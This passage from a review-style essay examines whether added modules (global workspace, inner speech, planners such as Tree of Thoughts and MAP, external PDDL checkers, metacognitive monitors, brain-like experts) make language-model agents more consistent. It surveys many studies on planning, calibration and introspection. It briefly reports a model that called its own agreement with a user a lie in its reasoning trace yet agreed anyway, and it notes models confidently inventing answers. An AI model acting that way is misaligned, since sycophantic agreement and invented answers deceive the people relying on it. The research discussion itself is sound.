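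A workspace makes the modules agree at a given moment but not necessarily over time. An insult might displace the agent's goal in one cycle, and a joke might displace the insult in the next. The workspace provides a channel but doesn't set priorities, so to keep to a purpose the agent would also need executive control, which gives the goal priority even when other content is more striking.

Engineers also have to make sure that the modules use the channel. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a network built to test this. One module reads only records that link one thing to another, and a second reads only records of locations. For example, if one record links a key to a red box and another places the red box in the kitchen, neither module can find the key alone. Two more modules have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The network weights the modules' messages with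 the same kind of formula that attention uses and broadcasts the mixture to all four.

The designers made the workspace the only route between modules, and proved a limit on what could pass between them when it was switched off. If a design leaves other routes open, a trained model can bypass the workspace, because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the information travels. A diagram of an agent may therefore show a workspace that contributes nothing to the agent's behaviour. Large pretrained models always have other routes.

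The forum post *What LLMs lack* argues that LLMs are weak at planning and cognitive control because they lack this kind of integration. According to the post, a transformer spreads information across many tokens and combines it only when choosing the next token, in a list of a few thousand numbers. A commenter replied that cognitive control had been improving, so the weakness need not reflect a difference in kind.

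### A language model as inner speech

In Buckner's design, the shared channel carries sentences. He starts from a dispute about why young children talk to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget regarded this as immature speech that children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became the silent inner speech of adults. A child learning to tie shoes, for instance, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which gives the steps in order and keeps the child's attention on the knot.

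A language model could do the same for other modules. It produces one token at a time, so the modules would receive a single series of instructions, in words people already find useful for describing goals and causes. Google's Inner Monologue robot, which moved blocks between bowls, worked this way.

Evidence from people gives this idea some support. Buckner cites an experiment in which adults repeated irrelevant sentences while working out which way they were facing. They did worse when the task required combining the shape of the room with other cues, perhaps because inner speech normally helps people do this. However, some people report having almost no inner speech. They do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several. If so, a machine might not need it for executive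 control.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from what the words mean. In another study Buckner describes, researchers trained models to write rows of dots before answering. The models then solved 94 to 100 percent of problems they could not solve without the dots. Writing more tokens gives a network more computation, even if the tokens are meaningless.

Reasoning in words can even make models less accurate. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models strings of letters that followed hidden rules and asked whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it reasoned step by step first. People also do worse on such tasks when they try to put the rules into words. These were 2024 models, but the result suggests that a coordinator that works in language would suit some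 modules better than others.

The main difficulty with the faculty proposal is that Buckner relies on the language model to coordinate the other modules, even though the model's inconsistency is what he wants to fix. If two wordings of a request lead the model to produce different inner sentences, every module that reads them will act differently. Other modules could correct this only if they kept something constant, such as a goal or a memory, and had enough influence to override the sentence.

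### Planning and the Game of 24

Planning means comparing possible courses of action before taking one. A habit is a learned response to a situation, made without comparing alternatives. A commuter takes the usual route out of habit. If the bridge is closed, the commuter plans by thinking through two detours before choosing one.

A language model that answers directly has little chance to plan, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it must continue. Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold from 2023, added a search. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Every solution takes three steps. For example, 3, 4, 8 and 11 can be solved as follows: 11 − 8 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

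| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 4, 11, 24 | No |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3, 11, 12 | No |
| 11 − 8 = 3 | 3, 3, 4 | Yes |

The most tempting step, 3 × 8, makes 24 but leaves 4 and 11, which cannot be combined with the 24 to make 24 again. A model that wrote this step first and could not go back would fail.

In Tree of Thoughts, the language model proposes several first steps, then judges whether the numbers left after each one can still make 24. A program keeps the most promising steps, up to five in the version that did best, and asks the model how each could continue. If 3, 3 and 4 are left, the model might propose 3 + 3 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. If the model judged the first steps correctly, the program has already dropped the branch that began with 3 × 8.

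With this search, GPT-4 solved 74 percent of the puzzles, compared with 7.3 percent when researchers prompted it directly. The search called the model many more times, so part of the gain may have come from making more attempts rather than from comparing them. The conventional program kept track of the branches and decided which to continue, so GPT-4 and the program did the planning together.

### A planner with six modules

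Tree of Thoughts has parts that propose and evaluate. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which has a fuller set of parts. They compare most of these parts to regions of the human brain.

Language models often planned routes between rooms with no connecting door, yet correctly called the same routes invalid when asked about them separately. This inconsistency was the starting point for the work published in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. According to that version, models can often carry out the functions planning needs but struggle to coordinate them.

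| Module | What it does | Brain region compared |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes actions | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the situation after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
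| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The TaskDecomposer might set the goal of freeing the largest disk. The Actor proposes two moves, and the Monitor sends back any that break the rules. The Predictor describes the position after each legal move, the Evaluator estimates its distance from the goal, and the program searches a couple of moves ahead before picking one. This continues until the Orchestrator reports success.

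Mondal and colleagues tested MAP on a disguised version of the puzzle, so that GPT-4 could not solve it from memory. With three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 prompted directly. It also did better than Tree of Thoughts and a method in which several copies of GPT-4 debated the answer. The copies all had the same job, so this comparison suggests that dividing the work helped, beyond the benefit of using more calls.

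The researchers then removed one part at a time. Removing the search or the TaskDecomposer reduced the number of problems solved, but the Monitor mattered most. Removing it raised the share of moves that broke the rules from zero to 31 percent. This is the most direct support for the faculty proposal in this section, because adding a part removed a contradiction between the model's statements about the rules and its moves.

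The researchers added coordination, however, not new abilities. All six modules were GPT-4 with different prompts, so the Monitor drew on knowledge that GPT-4 already had. The prompts included a few worked examples for each kind of task. MAP did poorly on an unfamiliar task, which a general faculty ought to handle. When Mondal and colleagues used examples from the Tower of Hanoi to prepare it for a different planning task, it solved only 6.6 percent of the problems. Given examples from the same puzzle, GPT-4 without the modules solved none, even with step-by-step reasoning.

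### Checking plans outside the model

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models should propose plans and leave the checking to other programs. He and his colleagues had found early models unreliable both at making plans and at judging them. A Monitor made from the same model could then approve a bad plan for the same reason that the Actor proposed it. (How well models judge their own work is a subject for "Metacognition".)

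An external checker needs a formal description of the problem, usually in a language called PDDL. In a delivery problem, for example, the action "drive" requires the truck to be in the city it is leaving and a road to connect that city to the next, and its effect is to change the truck's location. Starting from the initial situation, the checker tests each action's requirements in turn, applies its effects, and finally tests whether the package has arrived. It always gives the same result for the same plan.

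The checker guarantees only that a plan follows the rules in the formal description. If the model leaves out a road closure when it translates a customer's request, the checker will approve a plan to drive down the closed road. The model may also translate two wordings of the same request differently, and each translation may have its own valid plan. Checking plans therefore doesn't ensure that the model produces the same rules each time.

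*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that goes further by leaving the planning itself to a conventional program. A language model translates the request into PDDL, and other calls to the model correct the translation using a validator's error reports. The planning program then finds the plan. The table compares the system's results on two tasks with the earlier results from Mondal and colleagues. Mystery Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle in which misleading names replace the usual ones.

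| System | Delivery logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 17% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 as six modules (MAP) | 24% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted directly | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with an external planner | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with an external planner | 97.5% | 97.3% |

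The two teams used different samples of problems and different scoring, so small differences between their results mean little. But one call to Gemini 3 Flash did far better than six coordinated copies of GPT-4. The external planner greatly changed GPT-5.4's results but made almost no difference to Gemini's.

The planner also helped little with arranging meetings and trips, which are hard because the plans must satisfy many conditions at once. On trip planning, GPT-5.4 solved about 5 percent of the problems alone and 3 percent with the planner, while Gemini solved 98 percent either way. Whether a model needs a separate planner thus depends on the model and the task.

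### Planning inside one network

Companies now train models to reason at length before they answer, which also changes the comparison with Tree of Thoughts. A reasoning trace can include a first step of 3 × 8, the observation that 4 and 11 are left over, and a new attempt starting with 11 − 8. The search that once required a separate program can now take place within a single piece of text.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated planning problems in eight domains, some of which needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The models received the PDDL description and could not use tools, and a validator checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, which had half an hour for each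 problem, solved 234 but used far less computing power.

Meaningful names helped the models somewhat. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, but GPT-5 dropped to 152. In its traces, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have relied on similar problems from its training. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

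Some of this success may be closer to habit than to planning. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and requires no comparison of alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that one careless push can make unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 22. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

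Newer models still have trouble with planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tested reasoning and planning about topology, or how things connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra solved 82 percent of the easy planning problems and 18 percent of the hard ones. People solved almost 100 percent of the easy ones. On the full set of tasks, every model scored lower on planning than on reasoning.

### Whether learned planning is a faculty

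If a faculty is a capacity, recent models have at least part of a planning faculty. The gaps do not rule this out, because on Fodor's view a faculty that depends on others can be strong in one use and weak in another. *MindTopo* may reveal weak spatial understanding as much as weak planning. A capacity that came from training still counts, since a network can learn to compare alternatives, as people do.

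If a faculty is a structure, a model's plans alone can't show whether it has one. A model might use the same internal mechanism to plan deliveries, block stacking and trips, or it might have learned a separate method for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed procedure for Blocksworld looks like a separate method, while its success in disguised domains that it did not recognise suggests something more general. Researchers could test this by disabling the neurons that matter most for comparing options in one domain and checking whether planning gets worse in the others.

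Good planning inside a single network weakens the case for adding a planning module. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues for such a module by comparing language models to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who speak fluently and keep their general knowledge but cannot carry out plans with many steps. It describes the models as knowledgeable but "planning-fragile", and calls for an artificial prefrontal cortex with its own memory and computing hardware. However, the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, which a patient with such damage could hardly do.

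The comparison with patients may still hold for carrying out plans. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study wrote each plan in one go, for a world that changed only in the ways described. An agent has to act on its plan for hours, while messages arrive, tools fail and small errors add up. It might write an excellent plan and then stop following it, much as the earlier models stopped following the instruction in a long Stroop list.

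External planners and checkers remain useful because they take little compute and apply rules consistently. But this argument differs from Buckner's, since a PDDL checker is more like a calculator than a human faculty. It also needs a formal rule to check against, and no such rule determines which holiday someone should prefer. A plan checker therefore can't detect an error when a user talks a model out of its choice of holiday.

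## Metacognition

The Monitor in Mondal and colleagues' planner caught illegal moves that the same language model had proposed in another role. People can check themselves too. Psychologists call this ability metacognition and divide it into monitoring, which is judging how likely one is to be right, and control, which is acting on that judgment, for instance by checking the answer, asking someone or declining to answer. A student revising for a history exam is monitoring when she realises that she is unsure of the dates, and exercising control when she goes over them again.

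### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. It is sensitive if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other. Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets only the first seven right.

| | System A's confidence | System B's confidence |
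|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 to 7 (right) | 70% each | 99% each |
| Answers 8 to 10 (wrong) | 70% each | 90% each |
| Average confidence | 70% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. System B is badly overconfident, yet anyone who learned to distrust its answers at 90% confidence would find all three errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) similarly argues that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score uninformative.

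One measure of sensitivity, the AUROC, is the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Each system has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. System A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and System B scores 1.

### How metacognition could repair a contradiction

Suppose a museum's chatbot tells a visitor that last entry is at 4:30 and, ten messages later, that it is at 5:00. To correct this, the chatbot needs access to its earlier answer, in the context window or in a stored note, and has to detect the conflict. Detecting conflicts can take a lot of work, because a hundred earlier statements make 4,950 pairs to compare, and three statements can conflict even if no two of them do, as with a train's departure time, journey time and arrival time.

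The chatbot then needs a reason to prefer one time to the other, and confidence provides a reason only if it is sensitive. Otherwise, keeping the more confident answer would make the chatbot consistent, but even if one of the two times is correct, the chatbot would choose it in only half of cases. Confidence that reflects only a question's difficulty would not help either, because both times answer the same question. If nothing favours either time, the chatbot can look up the correct one or say that it isn't sure.

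A test on medical cases suggests that language models may be weak at detecting conflicts. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, meaning that it was higher for the right answer in about 88 percent of pairs of right and wrong answers. Confidence fell by 4.8 points when case information was missing, but did not fall significantly when the information conflicted. These conflicts were in the case descriptions, not between the model's own answers, but a model whose confidence does not fall when its evidence conflicts has less to prompt it to check its answer.

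### How well models judge their own answers

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes models' sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. On some tasks, such as predicting American football results, models have been more sensitive than people. However, experiments of this kind tend to be small, often with fewer than 50 examples.

The football experiment also compared calibration. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to predict the winners of each week's games and then estimate how many predictions would be right. People predicted 60.6 percent of games correctly, and their estimates missed the actual scores by 15.7 percentage points on average. ChatGPT predicted 66.4 percent correctly and missed by 9.4 points. Bard missed by 11.2 points, which was not significantly different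 from people's error.

ChatGPT's estimates had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points from week to week, while its accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. It gave nearly the same estimate whether its accuracy that week was high or low, so its good calibration resembles System A's. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Cash and colleagues also found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

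Sensitivity can also come from knowing which questions are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate this from self-knowledge. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. If the models know their own abilities, then when Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right.

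The models seemed to know what language models in general find difficult, but once Moran and Whiting allowed for some models being more accurate overall, they rarely found that a model knew what it found difficult itself. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Researchers would have to give people the same test to find out whether this defect is peculiar to models.

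Moran and Whiting found that mathematics only appeared to be an exception, because the reasoning models were trying to solve the problems when asked whether they could. They exclude this behaviour because they want to measure self-knowledge that doesn't depend on doing the task. When the aim is consistency, though, working out the answer again is a good way to check it.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

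If models judge themselves poorly, training might help. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They took a model's accuracy on a question to be the probability it gave to the correct option. They also measured its output consistency,

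consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity. The trained models could also no longer answer questions, so each was in effect a separate monitor made from a copy of the original.

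The monitors' predictions tracked accuracy on new arithmetic problems, which were similar to the training problems. In medicine and science, where the test topics were further from the training topics, predictions tracked output consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model tested on medical questions, predicted accuracy correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with true accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Monitors trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

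Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but it has to learn from its record how often it is right about each topic, as an outside observer would. They cite an experiment in which people's confidence in what they had seen also followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

The signal that transfers could help a model avoid contradictions. A model that can detect how concentrated its probabilities are can identify questions it might answer differently next time, even without a record of its earlier answers. The signal is also a better candidate for a horizontal faculty than anything in Han and colleagues' study, because it works the same way for arithmetic and medicine. But it doesn't indicate which of two answers is right. The study also covered only small models answering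 without reasoning, and Liu and colleagues cite early evidence that how well models assess themselves varies by subject.

### Acting on confidence

Monitoring makes a system more consistent only if the system acts on the results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, finds that recent leading models base some decisions on how confident they are in their own knowledge. The report also tested whether models can anticipate their answers before giving them, which might help them avoid contradicting themselves later. The models had limited success, and all but one may have used some other strategy to make up for being unable to anticipate their answers.

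Language models seem to be better at monitoring their own performance than at using that information to control their behaviour. In studies that Liu and colleagues review, models predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete, but the predictions did not improve as the models became familiar with the tasks, and reasoning models did no better than others. Models often failed to change their behaviour even when they had useful information about their likely performance.

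### Whether models can report their internal states

Introspection is a more demanding kind of monitoring. You know that your foot itches without watching yourself scratch it, while others have to infer it from your behaviour. Philosophers call this direct knowledge privileged access. Models sometimes seem to have it when they don't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their own temperature setting. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

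In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a score based on their brain activity and try to change it. They gave models sentences about moral and immoral acts, each with a label calculated from the model's internal activity. After enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences and write sentences that moved their activity in a requested direction.

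But models may be able to infer a sentence's label from its meaning. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed that simple classifiers given only the input predicted some of these labels as well as the models did. When they calculated other labels from internal activity in a way unrelated to meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. Aoki and colleagues removed the same shortcut from the test of control by making four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise an unexplained score. Any effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

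Another experiment tested whether models can monitor a conflict between beliefs, which is close to what repairing a contradiction requires. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France read a prompt claiming that the capital is Rome. The researchers calculated how strongly the model's internal activity favoured each city, and asked the model to predict the result as one of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time about the true belief and 54 percent about the false one. Singh and colleagues did at least as well with a classifier that saw only the names (here "France" and "Rome"), which scored 50 and 55 percent.

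The best-known evidence for introspection avoids this problem by changing the model's internal activity directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activity on a prompt about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity on prompts about other words. Lindsey then added the difference to Claude's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

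Claude might have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this in open models by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials too, and could not reliably tell the two cases apart when given both as answer choices. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

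In another experiment, more relevant to consistency, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't fit, and Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude called the word intentional. Claude was apparently comparing what it had said with a trace of what it had been about to say.

Even so, a model can avoid contradictions without introspection in this sense. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output, but a chatbot can correct the opening times it gave by rereading what it wrote. Human introspection is also unreliable. Singh and colleagues cite classic research showing that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. If people are fairly consistent despite this, poor introspection is unlikely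 to be the main reason models are inconsistent.

### Self-correction

Self-correction combines monitoring with control. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, the model answers a question, criticises its answer and then writes a new one. The last prompt tells it to fix any errors it found and otherwise keep its original reasoning.

This procedure can make answers worse. If a model gets a share p of its answers right, corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones, its accuracy changes by

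(1 − p)r − ph.

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, then reviews its answers, correcting 30 percent of the wrong ones and making 15 percent of the right ones wrong. It gains 9 percentage points and loses 10.5, so its accuracy falls even though it changed wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones. The more accurate a model is, the better it must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for self-correction to help.

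Early models often failed this test. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues as finding that models struggled to correct deeper reasoning errors without structured or verified guidance. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites later studies in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks. Harder benchmarks leave more errors to fix, so the lower scores suggest that the models were poor at telling their errors from their correct answers. Small models still have trouble. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that beyond some point, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy, even in those trained to reason.

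Self-correction may still make a model more consistent. According to *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated rounds of self-correction stabilize models' performance on a range of tasks as their uncertainty falls. But a model can settle on a wrong answer, and it might settle on different answers in different conversations.

Training on long reasoning has moved much of this process into the reasoning trace, where a model can criticise a step and try another before it answers. The training rewards correct final answers, and this outside feedback can teach a model which checks are worth making. This may be one reason the two models that Yang and colleagues retested with maximum reasoning never conceded a wrong answer to a puzzle.

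Better reasoning does not always bring better self-assessment. Liu and colleagues describe a study of digit manipulation in which long reasoning traces improved models' answers but made their confidence less sensitive to whether those answers were correct. Another study found that DeepSeek-R1 could not monitor the length of its own reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, some models worked through a procedure correctly and then gave a different answer, an error they would have caught by comparing the answer with their working.

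### Made-up answers and contradictions

A model that can't detect gaps in its knowledge may invent an answer, and may invent a different one when asked again. Missing metacognition could therefore explain both made-up answers and inconsistency. Park explains inconsistency in a similar way, though he traces the lack of metacognition to a lack of explicit memory.

The explanation works best for unstable guesses. If the museum's chatbot has no information about when last entry is, its probabilities may be spread over several times, and sampling will pick different times on different days. A monitor like those Yax and colleagues trained could detect the spread, and the chatbot could then reply "I don't know."

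But the two failures can also occur separately. A chatbot may invent a time, 4:30, and confidently repeat it to every visitor. Liu and colleagues cite research that found confident made-up answers across many models and tasks. Monitoring output consistency would not catch these. A chatbot might also be inconsistent without saying anything false, for example by recommending the Greek gallery to one visitor and the Roman gallery to another with the same interests.

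Calibration and sensitivity compare confidence with correct answers, so they do not apply to such recommendations, but output consistency does because it measures only how settled a choice is. A model that monitored its own output consistency might report that it has no firm preference instead of defending one gallery and then the other. Yax and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers, so it is not known whether the skill would transfer to choices without one.

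Good monitoring can even make a model change its answer more often. In Yang and colleagues' study, models conceded to a mistaken user about ten times as often on puzzles they could not solve as on puzzles they could. Conceding is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer and the user might. If a model's training rewards guessing, it may also invent an answer even when it has detected its own uncertainty (discussed in "Other explanations of systematic failure").

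### Missing, or present and unused

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* offers two explanations for why models state false things confidently. They may fail to recognise that the information is wrong, or recognise it but say it anyway because training has made them sycophantic. The conversations staged by Tang and colleagues fit the second explanation. In its reasoning trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro called its agreement a lie, but it still agreed, so the failure was in metacognitive control rather than monitoring.

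Other results suggest that models have information about themselves that their answers don't use. On three of Moran and Whiting's six benchmarks, a simple classifier using only surface features of the text the models wrote while deciding did better than their yes-or-no judgments. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the probabilities behind their answers showed that the injection had registered. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected pain state that changed its behaviour. Training could teach the model to name the state without error, but questioning alone almost never produced more reports than in control trials.

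Models may also lose some information when they put their confidence into words. The M-ratio, a measure from psychology, equals 1 when confidence reflects all the information that went into the answer. Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 in a study that asked models to state their confidence, and 0.85 to 1.05 in one that calculated confidence from token probabilities. The studies tested different models, so the comparison is rough. Stated confidence was also more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, where models gave one of the same three values more than 75 percent of the time.

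Models can learn to use information already present in their internal activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its internal activity during one of them and asked which one. Early in pretraining, a classifier trained on the model's activity was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which models detected up to 95.5 percent of injections into their internal activity after a little extra training.

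However, information inside a network is not enough for metacognition. Rubin and colleagues' classifier scored 37.2 percent, more than three times chance, on an untrained network with random weights. The researchers had also trained the classifier on the correct answers. A classifier trained this way to detect errors shows that a monitor could be built, but not that the model already has one.

Some errors may give the model no internal signal to use. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains mistakes, so a model can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. If the museum changed its hours after the model was trained, the model may be as confident in the old hours as it would have been in the new ones. A person who had visited the museum every week for years could make the same mistake until they saw the new hours posted on the door.

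## Whether adding components makes agents consistent

If the faculty proposal is right, an agent should become more consistent when engineers add the parts it lacks. Buckner suggests a similar test for a related dispute, in which researchers would build some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with general capacities to learn it, then see which are more successful or human-like. A test of the faculty proposal would also have to measure consistency.

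### What a fair test needs

A company might add a memory, a planner and a checker to its customer-service agent and find that the agent makes the same refund decision more often. The company can attribute the improvement to the new parts only if both versions run on the same language model. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents followed rules better as their models improved, without any new parts.

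Both versions also need the same amount of computing. Each added part usually calls the model again, and extra calls can help whatever the part is supposed to do. For example, suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p = 0.6, independently on each try. A scaffold with no memory, planner or checker could call it n times, where n is odd, and return the more common answer. Its accuracy would be

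A = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2,

and two separate uses of the scaffold would agree with probability A² + (1 − A)².

| Calls per question | Accuracy | Chance that two uses agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |

An agent with five modules that raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent has done no better than a majority vote among five independent calls. Voting also makes a model more consistent when it is usually wrong, so a fair test has to report accuracy as well as consistency. If each call is right 40 percent of the time, a vote among 25 calls is right only 15 percent of the time, but two such votes agree 74 percent of the time.

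The company should also remove each part in turn to find out which ones matter, though the results can mislead. If the refund policy is in both the agent's notes and its saved transcripts, removing either one may change nothing, and the company might conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of parts would avoid this mistake, but an agent with six parts would need 64 tests.

### Sorting information before a decision

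Lee and Park's study of student decisions comes closest to this standard. They compared the same models with and without a prompt to sort information into facts, assumptions and evaluative signals, and they measured consistency directly. The prompt reduced reversals, and in 29 of 31 comparisons it made a model's answers to a repeated problem more alike.

Part of such a gain can be an illusion, because the prompt makes the model reply in a fixed format with labelled fields, and two replies with the same labels look similar even if their contents differ. Imposing the format alone seemed to make the models more consistent. When Lee and Park compared only the contents of the fields, that effect disappeared, but the effect of sorting remained.

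They also tested a sham structure, like the placebo in a drug trial. About 45 percent of the improvement in repeated answers came from having any structure, and about 55 percent came from the three categories. Only the full method both made repeated answers more alike and reduced reversals.

When Lee and Park held the sorted information fixed, the models made almost the same decision every time, so most of the instability came from the sorting. One run might list "the professor accepts late essays" as a fact and another as an assumption, and the two lists would lead to different decisions. Reusing the first list helps because the model doesn't have to interpret the situation again.

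This is good evidence that added structure can improve consistency, but the structure was a prompt. A defender of the faculty proposal could call the prompt a substitute for executive control, but that would mean a page of instructions can provide at least some of what a module was supposed to provide.

### Brain-like modules inside a model

Engineers can also build modules into the network itself. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided each layer of a pretrained model into four experts, based on brain networks for language, logic, social understanding, and remembering or imagining events. A router assigns each token to one expert.

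The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 examples chosen to give each one its speciality. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on a much larger set of instructions. The experts were still specialised after this last stage. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores in mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Without the language expert, the model usually did no better than chance.

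For comparison, the researchers trained a model with general-purpose experts. This model skipped the specialised examples but received the same large set of instructions. It tended to do worse, so specialising the experts helped more than having experts alone. The published version (2026), which covers models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, reports that the brain-like design matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning tests.

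Its scores on two broad collections of tasks should be read with care, because they are the best that the model achieved with all its experts or with one removed. Picking the best of several results also gives a model extra attempts. The general-purpose experts had the same advantage, but an ordinary model did not, because it has no experts to remove.

None of these tests measured whether the model's answers agreed with one another. The closest was a comparison with human behaviour in seven classic psychology experiments, where the brain-like model resembled people more than the other models did. But people are inconsistent too, so a closer resemblance doesn't guarantee consistency. Three of the model's four experts each handle a different kind of subject matter. The fourth is based on a brain network involved in memory, but it doesn't store new events from one conversation to the next.

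A router can even add inconsistency. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes a modular model as

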